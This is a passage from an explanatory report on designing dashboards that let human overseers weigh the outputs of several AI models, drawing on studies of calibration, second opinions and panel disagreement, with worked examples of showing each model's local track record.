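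Doubt about models can also change the right decision. Sarma and colleagues asked participants to protect alpacas in Peru from freezing nights. Sending blankets cost $1,000, and failing to send them on a freezing night cost $5,000. With one trustworthy forecast, blankets are worth sending when the chance of a freezing night is at least 20% ($1,000 / $5,000). Suppose instead that three forecasts give 10%, 10% and 35%. Their average is about 18%, which favours not sending blankets, but someone who plans for the worst forecast would send them. Decision theorists disagree about which policy is right when nobody knows which forecast to believe.

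In the experiments, when forecasts were evenly spread, people gave more weight to the worst forecast than to the best, whether they saw each forecast as a curve or saw only a box marking the outer limits. But when most of the curves clustered near one end, people tended to discount the outlier. That is sensible if the forecasts are independent, but if five AI products share an engine, their five matching curves will make the only independent model look like an outlier. A box avoids this problem because duplicates don't change its limits, but it gives a poor model at the edge as much influence as a good one.

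### A face for each model

*AI-Spectra* (Eerlings, Vanbrabant and colleagues, 2024) proposes a dashboard that draws each model separately, as a small robot face, and stacks the faces above the answers the models chose. The height of a stack shows how many models agree. On each face, the number of eyes shows how many hidden layers the neural network has, the colour of the antenna shows which mathematical function its neurons use, and the position of the pupils shows how far its training images were shifted. Red cheeks mean low confidence.

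The researchers tried it on models that recognise handwritten digits, after removing those that performed poorly. All the models in their example recognised an ordinary image of a 3. When the researchers swapped its dark and light areas, the models gave differing answers. An overseer might then look for the model trained most on inverted images, but that model answered 1, with low confidence.

A face could mislead someone because it shows a model's training settings rather than how often the model is right. In this example, the model whose training looked most relevant gave a wrong answer. The researchers also chose models of similar accuracy, so the faces didn't have to distinguish strong models from weak ones. No users took part in the test, so it didn't measure whether people read the faces correctly or decide better with them. Stacking models by answer is still a clear way to show disagreement,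 and a team could replace the training details with each model's local precision. The next section covers experiments on whether people benefit from seeing separate AI verdicts.

### Telling people how reliable a source is

Telling people how reliable a source is can help them rely on it more appropriately. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009), 24 people decided whether to shoot at simulated soldiers. An aid identified friendly soldiers by their transponders and answered "unknown" for everyone else, including friends whose transponders had failed. The aid's reliability varied, and the researchers told half the participants how reliable it was. Those participants adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately when reliability changed. In the earlier study of a target-recognition aid, however, stating a false-alarm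 rate raised trust without making it more selective.

An overall reliability figure can't show which outputs to doubt. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied this problem in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft and recommended a response. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its continually updated confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the aid's accuracy better, and more often reversed their first response when that response wasn't working.

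These pilots could feel whether the aircraft was recovering, which is feedback that many overseers lack. They also used only one aid. A team using several models would have to calibrate each one before showing the models' confidence side by side.

Calibration alone may not change how closely people follow a model. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested rain forecasts on 150 people and loan repayment predictions on 175. Each person saw 20 cases, rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity or approve a loan, and then learned the outcome. Calibration cut the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. Yet it made little difference to how much people trusted the models or how closely their decisions followed them.

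Calibration can still improve decisions despite this result, because the experiment measured how closely decisions followed the predictions, not how good the decisions were. If people follow predictions equally closely whether or not they are calibrated, they should on average decide better when they are. An error of 6 to 9 points is also hard to notice in 20 cases, so participants had little chance to learn which model to trust more.

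A second adjustment worked better. People tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low probabilities as higher, so the software exaggerated the calibrated figures to compensate. It might show 90% when the real chance was 80%. In both tasks, decisions then followed the predictions more closely than with calibration alone. Part of that improvement may be statistical, since spreading the displayed numbers further apart can raise a correlation by itself. Exaggerated figures would be a poor choice for a dashboard with track records, because an overseer who counted outcomes would find that the "90%" cases came true only 80% of the time.

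Other studies suggest showing a model's record as well as its confidence. Nizri and colleagues cite an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's stated and observed accuracy affected people's trust much more than its confidence in each prediction did. They also cite Zhang and colleagues, who found that confidence scores helped people match their trust to the model but didn't by themselves improve joint decisions. One reason is that people can correct a model's mistakes only if they have information it lacks.

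### Why designers leave uncertainty out

Many dashboards omit uncertainty even though their designers know it matters. *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty* (Hullman, 2020) reports a survey of 90 people who regularly make charts for others and interviews with 13 influential designers. Most saw value in showing uncertainty, but leaving it out was the norm. Some feared overwhelming their readers or making the data look questionable. Others didn't have the necessary information or didn't know how to calculate uncertainty.

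The COVID-19 experiments partly support the fear of losing trust, since people gave high ratings to charts with less information. But unlike a newspaper, which has to win its readers' trust, a dashboard team should want overseers to trust a weak model less. A buyer faces a harder obstacle if the vendor supplies only a merged score, because no chart can then show how reliable each model is. The buyer therefore has to ask for the separate outputs before signing the contract.

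## Deciding whether to show each model's own answer

A buyer who has obtained each model's separate output still has to decide whether overseers should see it. In recent experiments, showing people every model's verdict mostly changed how often they followed the AI. It did little to help them notice when the AI was wrong, even though it reveals disagreement that a combined display hides.

### Following correct advice and overriding wrong advice

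Two rates describe how well someone uses a model's advice. Correct adherence is the share of the model's correct answers that the person follows. Corrective override is the share of its wrong answers that the person rejects. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right a share *a* of the time, then

person's accuracy = *a* × correct adherence + (1 − *a*) × corrective override

Suppose a model is right 75% of the time. Someone who follows 80% of its correct answers and rejects 40% of its wrong ones is right 70% of the time, while someone who follows every answer is right 75% of the time but catches no mistakes. A display can therefore raise accuracy just by making people follow the model more often, which is a poor result if the organisation employs them to catch mistakes. The clearest sign that a display helps people tell good advice from bad is that they follow a larger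 share of correct answers without rejecting a smaller share of wrong ones, or the reverse.

### Two verdicts on a used car

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had assessed each car from the photographs alone, from the specifications alone, and from both together. All participants saw the assessment based on both, and half also saw the other two. Three car experts had decided the correct answers.

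The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, both when the components agreed and when they disagreed. Agreement therefore gave participants no reason to trust the verdict more.

| | Components hidden | Components shown |
|---|---|---|
| Components agreed: correct adherence | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Components agreed: corrective override | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Components disagreed: correct adherence | 68.8% | 69.4% |
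| Components disagreed: corrective override | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When participants could see that the components agreed, they followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy on the cars where the components agreed still rose by 3.8 percentage points, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. Participants made no use of disagreement. Over all the cars, accuracy rose by 2.2 points, which could be chance.

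Showing the components would make people less accurate if it changed their behaviour in the same way but the model was right less than about 58% of the time. At that level, the effects of the 9.2-point rise in adherence and the 12.5-point fall in overrides cancel out.

Showing the components' answers could also do harm with a good model if missed mistakes are serious. For every 100 cars on which the components agreed, participants who saw their answers wrongly rejected about seven fewer correct verdicts but missed about three more wrong ones. The display therefore does more harm than good if missing a mistake is more than about 2.2 times as bad as rejecting a correct verdict, and many missed medical and security mistakes are far worse than that.

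Both components came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake. Participants had no record of how often either component had been right, and they never learned the correct answers. The override rates also rest on only eight wrongly assessed cars of each kind. On a real dashboard, agreement is usually some evidence of a correct answer, as it was in Kohli's panel of language models, so some extra trust is sensible. The experiment suggests that people may add that trust even where nothing justifies it.

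The reason disagreement had no effect is less clear. The combined verdict already took both kinds of evidence into account, so participants may have thought it had settled the conflict. The verdict based on photographs also tended to favour "reasonable", which could have made a conflict look routine. Nobody told participants what a conflict implied about the chance of a mistake.

Mishra and colleagues also gave half of each group short written explanations. These raised correct adherence from 69.9% to 74.6%. Overrides fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could be due to chance. Participants who saw both the components and the explanations had the highest accuracy, at 66.9%, but they would have scored 75% by following every verdict.

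### Panels of one, three and five

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested panels of separate AI advisers on 348 people. Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their partner again. Participants answered first, read each adviser's prediction and reasons, and then gave a final answer. The advisers were small statistical models called decision trees, and each was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases.

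To test panel size, the researchers gave 260 of the participants one, three or five advisers. Participants with three advisers did better than those with one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on income rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on dating rose from 64% to 68%. There was no significant difference on reoffending, and participants with five advisers did not do significantly better than those with one on any task. Always copying one adviser would have given 70% accuracy on dating, which is still higher than the median for participants with three advisers.

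The other 88 participants saw three advisers with human faces, names and a conversational style. Their accuracy was no different from that of people who saw three plain advisers, so giving each model a personality is unlikely to help overseers judge it.

Unanimity had a large effect. The table covers cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the majority of a three-adviser panel.

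| Task | Switched to a correct majority: unanimous | Switched to a correct majority: 2–1 | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: unanimous | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

This is the same tradeoff as with the cars. A unanimous panel persuaded people whether it was right or wrong. In this case, however, following it was often justified, because unanimous panels were more accurate than divided ones.

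When one of five advisers dissented, participants were significantly less likely to switch to the majority's answer on two of the three tasks. On the reoffending task, they switched 67% of the time when the panel was unanimous, 38% when it split 4–1, and 21% when it split 3–2. Their final answers were more accurate than their first ones after 4–1 splits but not after 3–2 splits. The 3–2 splits also lowered their confidence on two of the three tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to hesitation and confusion.

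Simple arithmetic offers another explanation. If advisers are equally accurate and make independent errors, the odds that the majority is right depend only on its lead:

odds that the majority is right = (*p* / (1 − *p*))^lead

For advisers who are right 70% of the time, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 7/3. A 3–2 majority leads by one vote, so it is right 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser. A 4–1 majority is right 93% of the time and a 5–0 majority 99%. Participants' own first answers were right 64% of the time, only slightly less often than a 3–2 majority, so it was reasonable for them to hesitate. The decision trees were all trained on the same 500 cases, so their errors were probably correlated, which would make the percentages for the 4–1 and 5–0 majorities too high.

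### Why good panels still look divided

An overseer who sees every verdict will see a lot of disagreement, even if nothing is wrong. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how much disagreement to expect. Condorcet's theorem, from 1785, states that if independent advisers are each right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows. But a larger panel also makes it more likely that at least one adviser will be wrong.

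Sasahara and colleagues define visible dissent as a split with at least two votes on each side. For *K* independent advisers who are each right with probability *p* and wrong with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, its probability is

*P*(visible dissent) = 1 − *p*^(*K*−1) × (*Kq* + *p*) − *q*^(*K*−1) × (*Kp* + *q*)

The first term after the 1 is the chance that all the advisers, or all but one, are right. The second is the chance that all, or all but one, are wrong. Subtracting both from 1 gives the chance of a visible split.

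| Advisers | Each 90% accurate: majority right | Each 90% accurate: visible split | Each 70% accurate: majority right | Each 70% accurate: visible split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.1% | 8% | 83.7% | 44% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 26% | 90.1% | 85% |
| 20 | over 99.999% | 61% | 96.7% | 99% |

With 20 advisers at 90% accuracy, the majority is almost never wrong, yet the overseer sees them disagree in 61% of cases. An overseer who investigated every disagreement would mostly be checking correct answers.

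If advisers are right less than 80% of the time, visible dissent eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority as the panel grows. This happens at 14 advisers when each is right 70% of the time, and at 6 when each is right 60% of the time. At 80% accuracy or above, it never happens. For *K* advisers who are each right with probability *p* and wrong with probability *q*, the chance of a nearly unanimous panel shrinks roughly as *p*^*K*, and the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly as (2√(*pq*))^*K*. The two shrink at the same rate when *p* = 2√(*pq*), which gives *p* = 4*q*, or *p* = 0.8.

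Sasahara and colleagues propose the 4/5 boundary as a guide to which panel sizes are worth testing on people. It isn't a rule for choosing a display, because the two events it compares, a split panel and a correct one, can occur together. For a dashboard with three to ten models, the expected rate of splits is more useful. A team can tell overseers in advance that a panel like theirs should split on, say, a quarter of cases, so that overseers don't mistake an ordinary split for a malfunction.

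The formula assumes that advisers are equally accurate and make errors independently, but real advisers differ in accuracy and their errors are correlated. When Sasahara and colleagues simulated correlated errors, panels split less often and were unanimously wrong more often. If a panel splits much less often than the formula predicts, its members may be making the same mistakes, although easy cases and unequal accuracy can also reduce splits.

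### When the second opinion is worse

Neither the car experiment nor the panel experiment tested what happens when one model is better than another. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, the components shared a single combined verdict of fixed accuracy, and Tsuchiya and Baba made every adviser equally accurate. Psychologists, including Budescu and colleagues in 2003, have studied unequal human advisers. Mishra and colleagues cite that 2003 work as finding that people feel surer of a combined judgement when its sources agree. An overseer can therefore feel sure because the advisers agree, without knowing which of them deserved the trust.

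Experiments on second opinions come closer to the problem of models that differ in reliability. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone got advice from an AI that was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. In the first experiment, with 428 participants, some also saw another person's answer to each review. The researchers had collected these answers earlier from workers who agreed with the AI often, about half the time, or rarely. The published agreement rates imply that the three sets of answers were right about 72%, 52% and 42% of the time.

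These figures make it possible to compare how people reacted to a disagreement with how much it should have mattered.

| Second opinion | Chance that the AI is right | Chance that a typical participant followed the AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 87% |
| Disagrees, from the 72% source | 57% | 67% |
| Disagrees, from the 42% source | 74% | 73% |

The last column comes from Lu and colleagues' statistical model of individual answers. Disagreement from the better source was real evidence against the AI's answer. When the worse source disagreed, the AI was still right 74% of the time, so the disagreement was almost worthless as evidence. It nevertheless made participants 14 points less likely to follow a correct AI answer, compared with 20 points for disagreement from the better source.

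The worse source also disagreed with the AI on 70% of the reviews, compared with 23% for the better one. As a result, the worse source reduced people's overall use of the AI the most. A noisy model on a dashboard could similarly reduce overseers' use of a good one if they see both models' verdicts but no track record.

Second opinions made participants less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. With the better source, participants accepted the AI's wrong answers 12 percentage points less often but also rejected its correct answers 6 points more often. These effects cancel out when the AI is right about 66% of the time, so a routine second opinion of this quality should help people who use a less accurate AI and hurt people who use a more accurate one. The AI in this experiment was right 75% of the time, and participants' accuracy did not change significantly. They took longer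 to decide when the second opinion came from either of the two weaker sources.

The second experiment had 516 participants, some of whom read that the second opinions came from another AI. These opinions were the same human answers with a new label, and the label made no significant difference. A real second model on a dashboard might make different mistakes from the human workers, so the experiment tested only the effect of the label.

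Disagreement made people doubt the AI in this study but had no effect on the car buyers. A likely reason is that Lu and colleagues showed two separate advisers and let participants choose between them, whereas the car buyers saw a final verdict in which the conflict seemed already resolved. A dashboard that puts a large merged score above small individual scores resembles the car experiment, so its overseers may overlook conflicts among the individual scores.

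### Asking for a second opinion, or reading the other side's reasons

In Lu and colleagues' third experiment, people could request a second opinion. Only 34% to 39% of those with the option used it. The 31 people who consulted the better source followed 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% for similar people without the option, and they did not reject significantly more correct ones. This is the most promising result of the three experiments, but it comes from a small comparison that the researchers added afterwards. Overall, people offered the better source, including those who never used it, still rejected more correct answers than people without the option.

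The benefit also depends on people asking at the right moments, which these participants did not do very well. Those who consulted the better source did so on 51% of the reviews that the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. Overseers who request a second opinion only when a case feels difficult will miss mistakes in cases that look easy.

A display can also give the dissenting model's reasons. In *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), Reingold, Shen and Talati asked 178 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones. Two models disagreed on all 20 reviews, and the main model was wrong on 8. Some participants saw the main model's verdict with the words that supported it highlighted. Others also saw the second model's opposite verdict with its own supporting words highlighted.

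People who saw a second model disagree with the main model followed the main model's mistakes significantly less often. They also followed them less often than a group that saw evidence for and against from the main model alone, so having more to read does not fully explain the difference.

However, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, or from the 61% that a separate group scored without AI. People who read both models' reasons agreed with the main model about as often as people who had never seen its verdicts. The two explanations seem to have cancelled out, leaving participants to use their own judgement. That is useful if the overseer knows something the models don't, such as a patient's history. Otherwise, the organisation has paid for two models but gets roughly the decision the overseer would have made without them.

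Over a wider set of reviews, the main model was right 87% of the time and the second model 79%, but the second appeared on screen only as "another model". Reingold and colleagues did not test whether knowing the difference in accuracy would have helped.

The order of the answers on a screen also matters. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the language model GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's preferred answer was right and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, where it was wrong. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. If a dashboard lists models alphabetically, the first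 model may therefore influence users more because of its name.

### The case for one merged answer

Tsuchiya and Baba review research on human advice, which finds that people like to compare opinions and choose between them but rarely do better than a simple average or majority vote. Their own experiment and the car experiment support this, since many participants would have scored higher by copying the AI. Merging the models' answers also saves the overseer time, which matters when the queue is long.

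A merged answer is therefore a good default when the models answer the same question, the team has checked on local cases that the combination performs better than the best single model, and the overseer has no independent information about the case. An identity administrator who sees only that a login looks risky has no such information, so individual verdicts would give them more to read without helping them choose between the verdicts.

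The argument assumes that the merged answer makes good use of the models, which a majority vote fails to do when two weak models outvote a strong one. It also assumes that the average result is what matters. An organisation that keeps a person in the process to catch rare, serious mistakes needs a display that helps that person override wrong answers more often, even if overall accuracy stays the same.

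### Showing only the conflicts

Mishra and colleagues suggest showing each model's answer only when the answers conflict. Overseers would then not be falsely reassured by seeing the models agree, and could save their attention for the cases that may need it. This suits overseers who can examine the case themselves, such as radiologists with a scan in front of them. In the earlier head-scan study, seeing the conflicts would have given the radiologists a reason to look again at the scans where they had both missed a bleed.

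Before adopting this design, the team should check that conflicts predict mistakes. If the merged answer is wrong in 5% of cases where the models agree and 30% of cases where they conflict, a conflict is a useful warning. If the rates are 10% and 12%, the marker would only add work. The screen should also show the error rate beside each conflict, because the car buyers ignored unexplained conflicts.

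This design can't hide agreement completely. Overseers will soon learn that the models agreed on any case without a conflict marker, and they may relax as the car buyers did. The results above don't show how strong that effect would be. A team can guard against it by having overseers check a random sample of unanimous cases, which also measures how often the models agree on a wrong answer.

The threshold for showing a conflict should depend on how serious the risk is. For routine decisions among ten models, one dissenting answer is unremarkable, and the team might show a conflict only when there are at least two. But if a single answer indicates a brain bleed or a stolen password, the dashboard should show it regardless of how the other models answered. Sasahara and colleagues make the same exception for minority answers that point to a serious risk.

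### Why the verdicts need a record beside them

Always showing every model's verdict makes sense when the models detect different things, such as appendicitis and fractures, because their verdicts can't be combined by majority vote. Auditors and the people who maintain the models also need the full set. When models answer the same question, their verdicts are hard to interpret unless the overseer knows how good each model is.

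Suppose model A is right 90% of the time, model B is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 42% of yes-or-no cases, and A is right in 86% of those. But an overseer who sees only "A: yes, B: no" has no reason to prefer either answer.

A third model can make matters worse. If model C is also right 60% of the time, B and C will agree with each other against A in 18% of all cases, and A will be right in 80% of those. The screen would show a 2–1 majority for the answer that is usually wrong. Many overseers would probably accept it, given how readily Tsuchiya and Baba's participants followed majorities.

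For any two models on yes-or-no questions, a team can calculate how often the better one wins a conflict, whether or not their errors are independent. Exactly one of them is right each time they disagree. If they disagree on a share *D* of cases and their accuracies differ by *d*, then

share of conflicts in which the better model is right = (1 + *d*/*D*) / 2

If two models have accuracies of 85% and 80% and disagree on 10% of cases, the more accurate model is right in (1 + 0.05/0.10) / 2, or 75%, of the disagreements, even though the accuracies differ by only five points. If the accuracies were equal, each model would be right in half the disagreements, and the overseer would have to decide on other grounds.

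This figure is the most useful one to print beside a conflict, because the overseer has to decide at that moment which model to believe. It fits on one line, for example "When these two disagree, A has been right 75% of the time." Uncertainty in either model's accuracy makes the figure uncertain too, and small errors in *d* change it a lot when *D* is small. If the five-point difference above were really two points, the share would be 60%. Where conflicts matter most, the team should label a sample of them directly. At 10% disagreement, the team would need about 950 ordinary cases to collect the 95 conflicts required for a margin of error of 10 points.

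Such a line may not change what overseers do. In the drone experiment by Walliser and colleagues, people who had performance information still distrusted drones that were always right. The line is more likely to work if it appears with the conflict, names both models and covers the kind of case on the screen, but a team would have to test that on its own overseers.

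## Laying out a dashboard that keeps each model's record visible

A dashboard can show a model's record beside an alert only if the software has stored which model raised the alert. A team building or redesigning a dashboard should therefore decide what data to store before designing the layout.

### Store the source and version of every output

For each output, the team should store the model's name, version, settings and alert threshold, the type of case, the raw score and the time. Later it should add whether anyone saw the output, what they did about it and what turned out to be true. The separate outputs are worth saving even if the first version of the screen doesn't use them, because nobody can reconstruct each model's record from merged scores. Saving them is more complicated than storing only the merged score, especially when vendors use different formats.

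Staff decisions are an easy source of information about a model's errors. In a US Medicare pilot called WISeR, AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised that to 84%, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Reviewers therefore approved at least 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. A screen could show "Reviewers approved 58 of 100 such requests" beside the next request the AI doesn't approve. A reversal shows only that a reviewer disagreed with the AI, so someone should still label a random sample of requests without seeing the AI's or the reviewer's decision.

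### Recalibrate each model, then merge

Next, the team uses local outcomes to convert each output into the chance that the problem is real. For an alert that is either on or off, this is the model's local precision. For a score, the team can sort past cases into score bands, such as 60% to 80%, and replace each score with the share of positive cases in its band. A fitted curve needs fewer cases than a set of bands, but it can be badly wrong in ranges where the team has little data. If a licence forbids changes to the vendor's model, the team can keep the original score and print the observed share next to it.

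The team can merge the recalibrated outputs in two ways. It can count past outcomes for each pattern of flags, such as "A flagged and B did not". These counts reflect any mistakes the models share, so the team doesn't have to assume that the models err independently. But *k* models can produce 2^*k* − 1 patterns with at least one flag, which is 3 for two models, 7 for three and 1,023 for ten. Most of the 1,023 would have no past cases. With more than three or four models, the team will usually have to add up a weight for each model's flag or lack of one, as described earlier. It should count products that share an engine as one, and then recalibrate the total.

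### State the record as a frequency

The line beside an alert should give the record as a frequency, and the simplest way is to print the real count with the percentage after it, such as "45 of 100 such alerts were correct (45%)". An AUC helps a manager compare models but doesn't help an overseer decide whether to open this alert. A percentage does, but it hides the amount of evidence, since 9 of 20 and 450 of 1,000 are both 45%. Real counts show the amount of evidence but are hard to compare quickly. Few people would notice at a glance that the rate for 32 of 121 is about 22 times the rate for 12 of 992.

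"Such alerts" has to mean alerts like the one on the screen. In the earlier example of two monitors, 45% of monitor A's alerts are correct, but the figure is 26% for cases that monitor B did not flag. If the overseer can see that B did not flag the case, the dashboard should show 26%, because 45% would overstate the risk.

The dates of the sample belong on the same line. The version and threshold can be one click away, as long as the line turns grey when either changes.

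### Expired and missing records

A record should expire immediately when the model's version, settings or threshold changes, or when the organisation starts using the model on a different group of people. It should also expire with age, because cases change even when the model doesn't. A short time limit catches changes sooner but leaves fewer cases to count. For example, a model that raises five alerts a week produces 65 in three months, so under a three-month limit it would never reach the 95 needed for a margin of 10 points. The team could instead use that model's latest 95 labelled alerts and show the date of the oldest.

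When an alert comes from an untested model, the dashboard should grey out only the model's record. If the whole alert faded, overseers might mistake a warning of a serious problem for a minor one.

After a vendor updates a model, the team can hide the old version's figure or keep it in grey, as in "Version 3: not yet measured. Version 2: 43 of 95 correct (45%)." Keeping it is usually better, because most updates leave some of the model's behavior unchanged and because a vendor then can't erase a bad record by releasing a new version. Hiding it makes sense if early results suggest that the update has reversed the model's errors, for instance from too confident to too cautious.

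For a model with no local record, the line could read "No local record". The team could add an estimate, labelled as such, that combines the vendor's sensitivity and specificity with the local base rate. Many lines will start out grey, since most radiology AI systems now in use lack robust performance monitoring, according to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026). The grey lines show a manager which models to measure first.

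### Two monitors on one screen

Suppose the team has labelled all 1,171 cases that monitor A or monitor B flagged between July and September. The old screen sorts cases by number of flags and puts the newest first within each group. The new screen sorts them by the share of similar past cases that were real. Five cases are waiting at 10:00.

| Case | Flagged by | Old place | Old text | New place | New text (July to September) |
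|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:05 | A and B | 1 | 2 flags | 1 | A and B flagged: 48 of 58 were real (83%) |
| 9:50 | B | 2 | 1 flag | 3 | Only B flagged: 12 of 992 were real (1%) |
| 9:40 | B | 3 | 1 flag | 4 | Only B flagged: 12 of 992 were real (1%) |
| 9:20 | A | 4 | 1 flag | 2 | Only A flagged: 32 of 121 were real (26%) |
| 9:10 | B | 5 | 1 flag | 5 | Only B flagged: 12 of 992 were real (1%) |

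The top case stays where it was, because two flags are better evidence than one. The order improves in the middle, where the 9:20 case moves ahead of two that are far less likely to be real. An overseer with time for 179 checks per quarter would find about 53 problems using the old screen, 48 of them among the cases with two flags, and 80 using the new screen.

Monitor B is useful despite its poor record. An overseer with time for 58 checks would find 48 problems by starting with the cases both monitors flagged, but only about 26 by picking from A's alerts at random.

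The cases that only B flagged contain 12 real problems, so the screen shouldn't drop them. A line at the bottom of the queue could read "992 cases flagged only by B, about 12 probably real." If catching a problem is worth 30 checks, as in the earlier example, these cases aren't worth checking one by one. The team should still check a random sample of 50 each quarter. At the current rate, the sample would probably contain one real problem or none. If an update raised the rate to 10%, the sample would contain about five, and the team would know to move B's cases up the queue.

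Ranking alerts by probability works when they all concern the same problem. If some problems are more serious than others, the team should rank alerts by probability multiplied by the harm of a missed case.

Now suppose the team adds monitor C, which has only 12 labelled alerts, 2 of them correct. Its observed precision is 17%, but the Wilson method gives a plausible range of 5% to 45% for the true figure. Monitor C could be about as bad as B or as good as A. Its line might read, in grey: "Only C flagged: 2 of C's 12 alerts were correct. Too few to rate." The line uses all of C's alerts because 12 are too few to split by whether A and B also flagged.

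The team still needs a number to place C's cases in the queue. The raw share of correct alerts is a poor choice with so few alerts, because a new model that was right on its only alert would go to the top with 100%, and one that was wrong on all of its first 12 would go to the bottom with 0%. Adding some imaginary alerts of typical quality makes the estimate steadier. If the team adds ten alerts at 11%, the precision of A and B's merged queue, the estimate for C is (2 + 1.1) / (12 + 10), or 14%, which would place its cases between those that only A flagged and those that only B flagged. With the same method, a model with no correct alerts out of 12 would get 5%, and a model with one out of one would get 19%.

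When B and C both flag a case, the team has no record for that combination. The team can rank the case by the higher of the two estimates and mark the combination as unmeasured.

If nobody checks C's alerts, the line will stay grey. The team could have overseers check ten of them a week, whatever their place in the queue, which would bring C's record to 95 alerts in a little over eight weeks.

### Conflicts and the detail behind them

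A and B disagree on 1,113 of the 1,171 flagged cases (95%), so marking every conflict on this screen would be useless. The text beside each case already shows what that kind of disagreement has meant in the past. If past cases show that some rarer conflicts deserve a second look, the team could mark only those, such as cases that A doesn't flag but B gives one of its highest scores.

A hospital that uses only one model for a task can check its results against other models. In a method Stanford HAI describes for detecting brain bleeds, five smaller models examine the same scan as the main model, and their agreement with it indicates how far to trust its result. The method doesn't require access to the inner workings of the commercial product. But all six models could miss the same bleed, so the hospital still has to count how often the main model is wrong when the others agree with it.

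Everything else can go one click away, in a view that should depend on the reader. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital where a senior radiologist audits diagnoses and clinical safety officers watch for a decline in the AI's performance. The radiologist needs each model's answer on the scan in question, while a safety officer needs reliability diagrams and a chart of precision over time with a break at each update. A compliance officer needs the stored versions and decisions.

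In Collibra's dashboard, clicking on a bar opens a list of the models or use cases it represents. This is a good way to get from a total to its parts, but to help an overseer decide what to check, the list would also need a column showing how often each model has been right.

### Agents whose models change

The name of an AI agent on a dashboard may not identify a single model. Some products route each request to one of several models, and an agent may use more than one model during a long task. Providers also replace the model behind a name, as Google did when it redirected requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The team should therefore store the model and version that the provider reports for each step, since they may differ from what the team requested.

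If the provider doesn't report this, the team can only keep a record for the routed service as a whole. That record can go out of date even if no model changes. Suppose a router sends 80% of tasks to a model that succeeds 95% of the time and the rest to a cheaper one that succeeds 70% of the time. Overall, 90% of tasks succeed. If the provider switches to an even split of similar tasks, the overall success rate falls to 82.5%. The team should grey out the record if the weekly rerun of fixed cases described earlier reveals such a shift.

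Routing can also make the better model look worse, because routers tend to give it the harder work.

| | Hard tasks completed | Easy tasks completed | All tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 720 of 900 (80%) | 98 of 100 (98%) | 818 of 1,000 (82%) |
| Cheap model | 50 of 100 (50%) | 810 of 900 (90%) | 860 of 1,000 (86%) |

The strong model does better on both hard and easy tasks but has the lower total. An overseer who saw only the totals would therefore check the strong model's work more often than the weak one's. Keeping a separate record for each type of task avoids this, although too many types would leave too few cases in each to judge a model by. Someone should assign the type before the agent starts, since a task that went badly tends to look harder afterwards.

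Each model's record should count finished tasks rather than individual steps. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete only about 82% of ten-step tasks without an error, so its per-step accuracy would make it look far more dependable than it is.

Models' self-reported confidence shouldn't appear in a shared column, because some models overstate it much more than others. The team can use each model's own history to show how often its results passed review at a given confidence level: "When this version reported 90% or more on coding tasks, 49 of 60 results passed review (82%)." That history no longer applies once the version changes or the team rewords the request for a confidence figure.

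### Hospital labels and pollster ratings

Hospitals already have some experience with records of this kind. In 2020 researchers at Duke published a one-page "Model Facts" label for Sepsis Watch, the hospital's sepsis model. The label described the model's intended use and its performance on local patients, and included a warning to staff not to use the model in intensive care without further evaluation.

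US regulators later took up the idea. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health-record software have had to provide 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply. These include who paid for the tool, which patients it is meant for, how its developers validated it and how well it performs. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared these attributes to a nutrition label.

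Clinicians rarely opened these labels during care, according to Nonalgorithmic's summary of the government's reasons for dropping the requirement. A record placed one click away on a dashboard may also go unread. A general description of a model also doesn't help a nurse much with the alert in front of her. A line beside the alert avoids both problems, though the experience with labels doesn't show that nurses would act on it. Some people who commented on the government's proposal pointed out that the real users of the full label are a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams.

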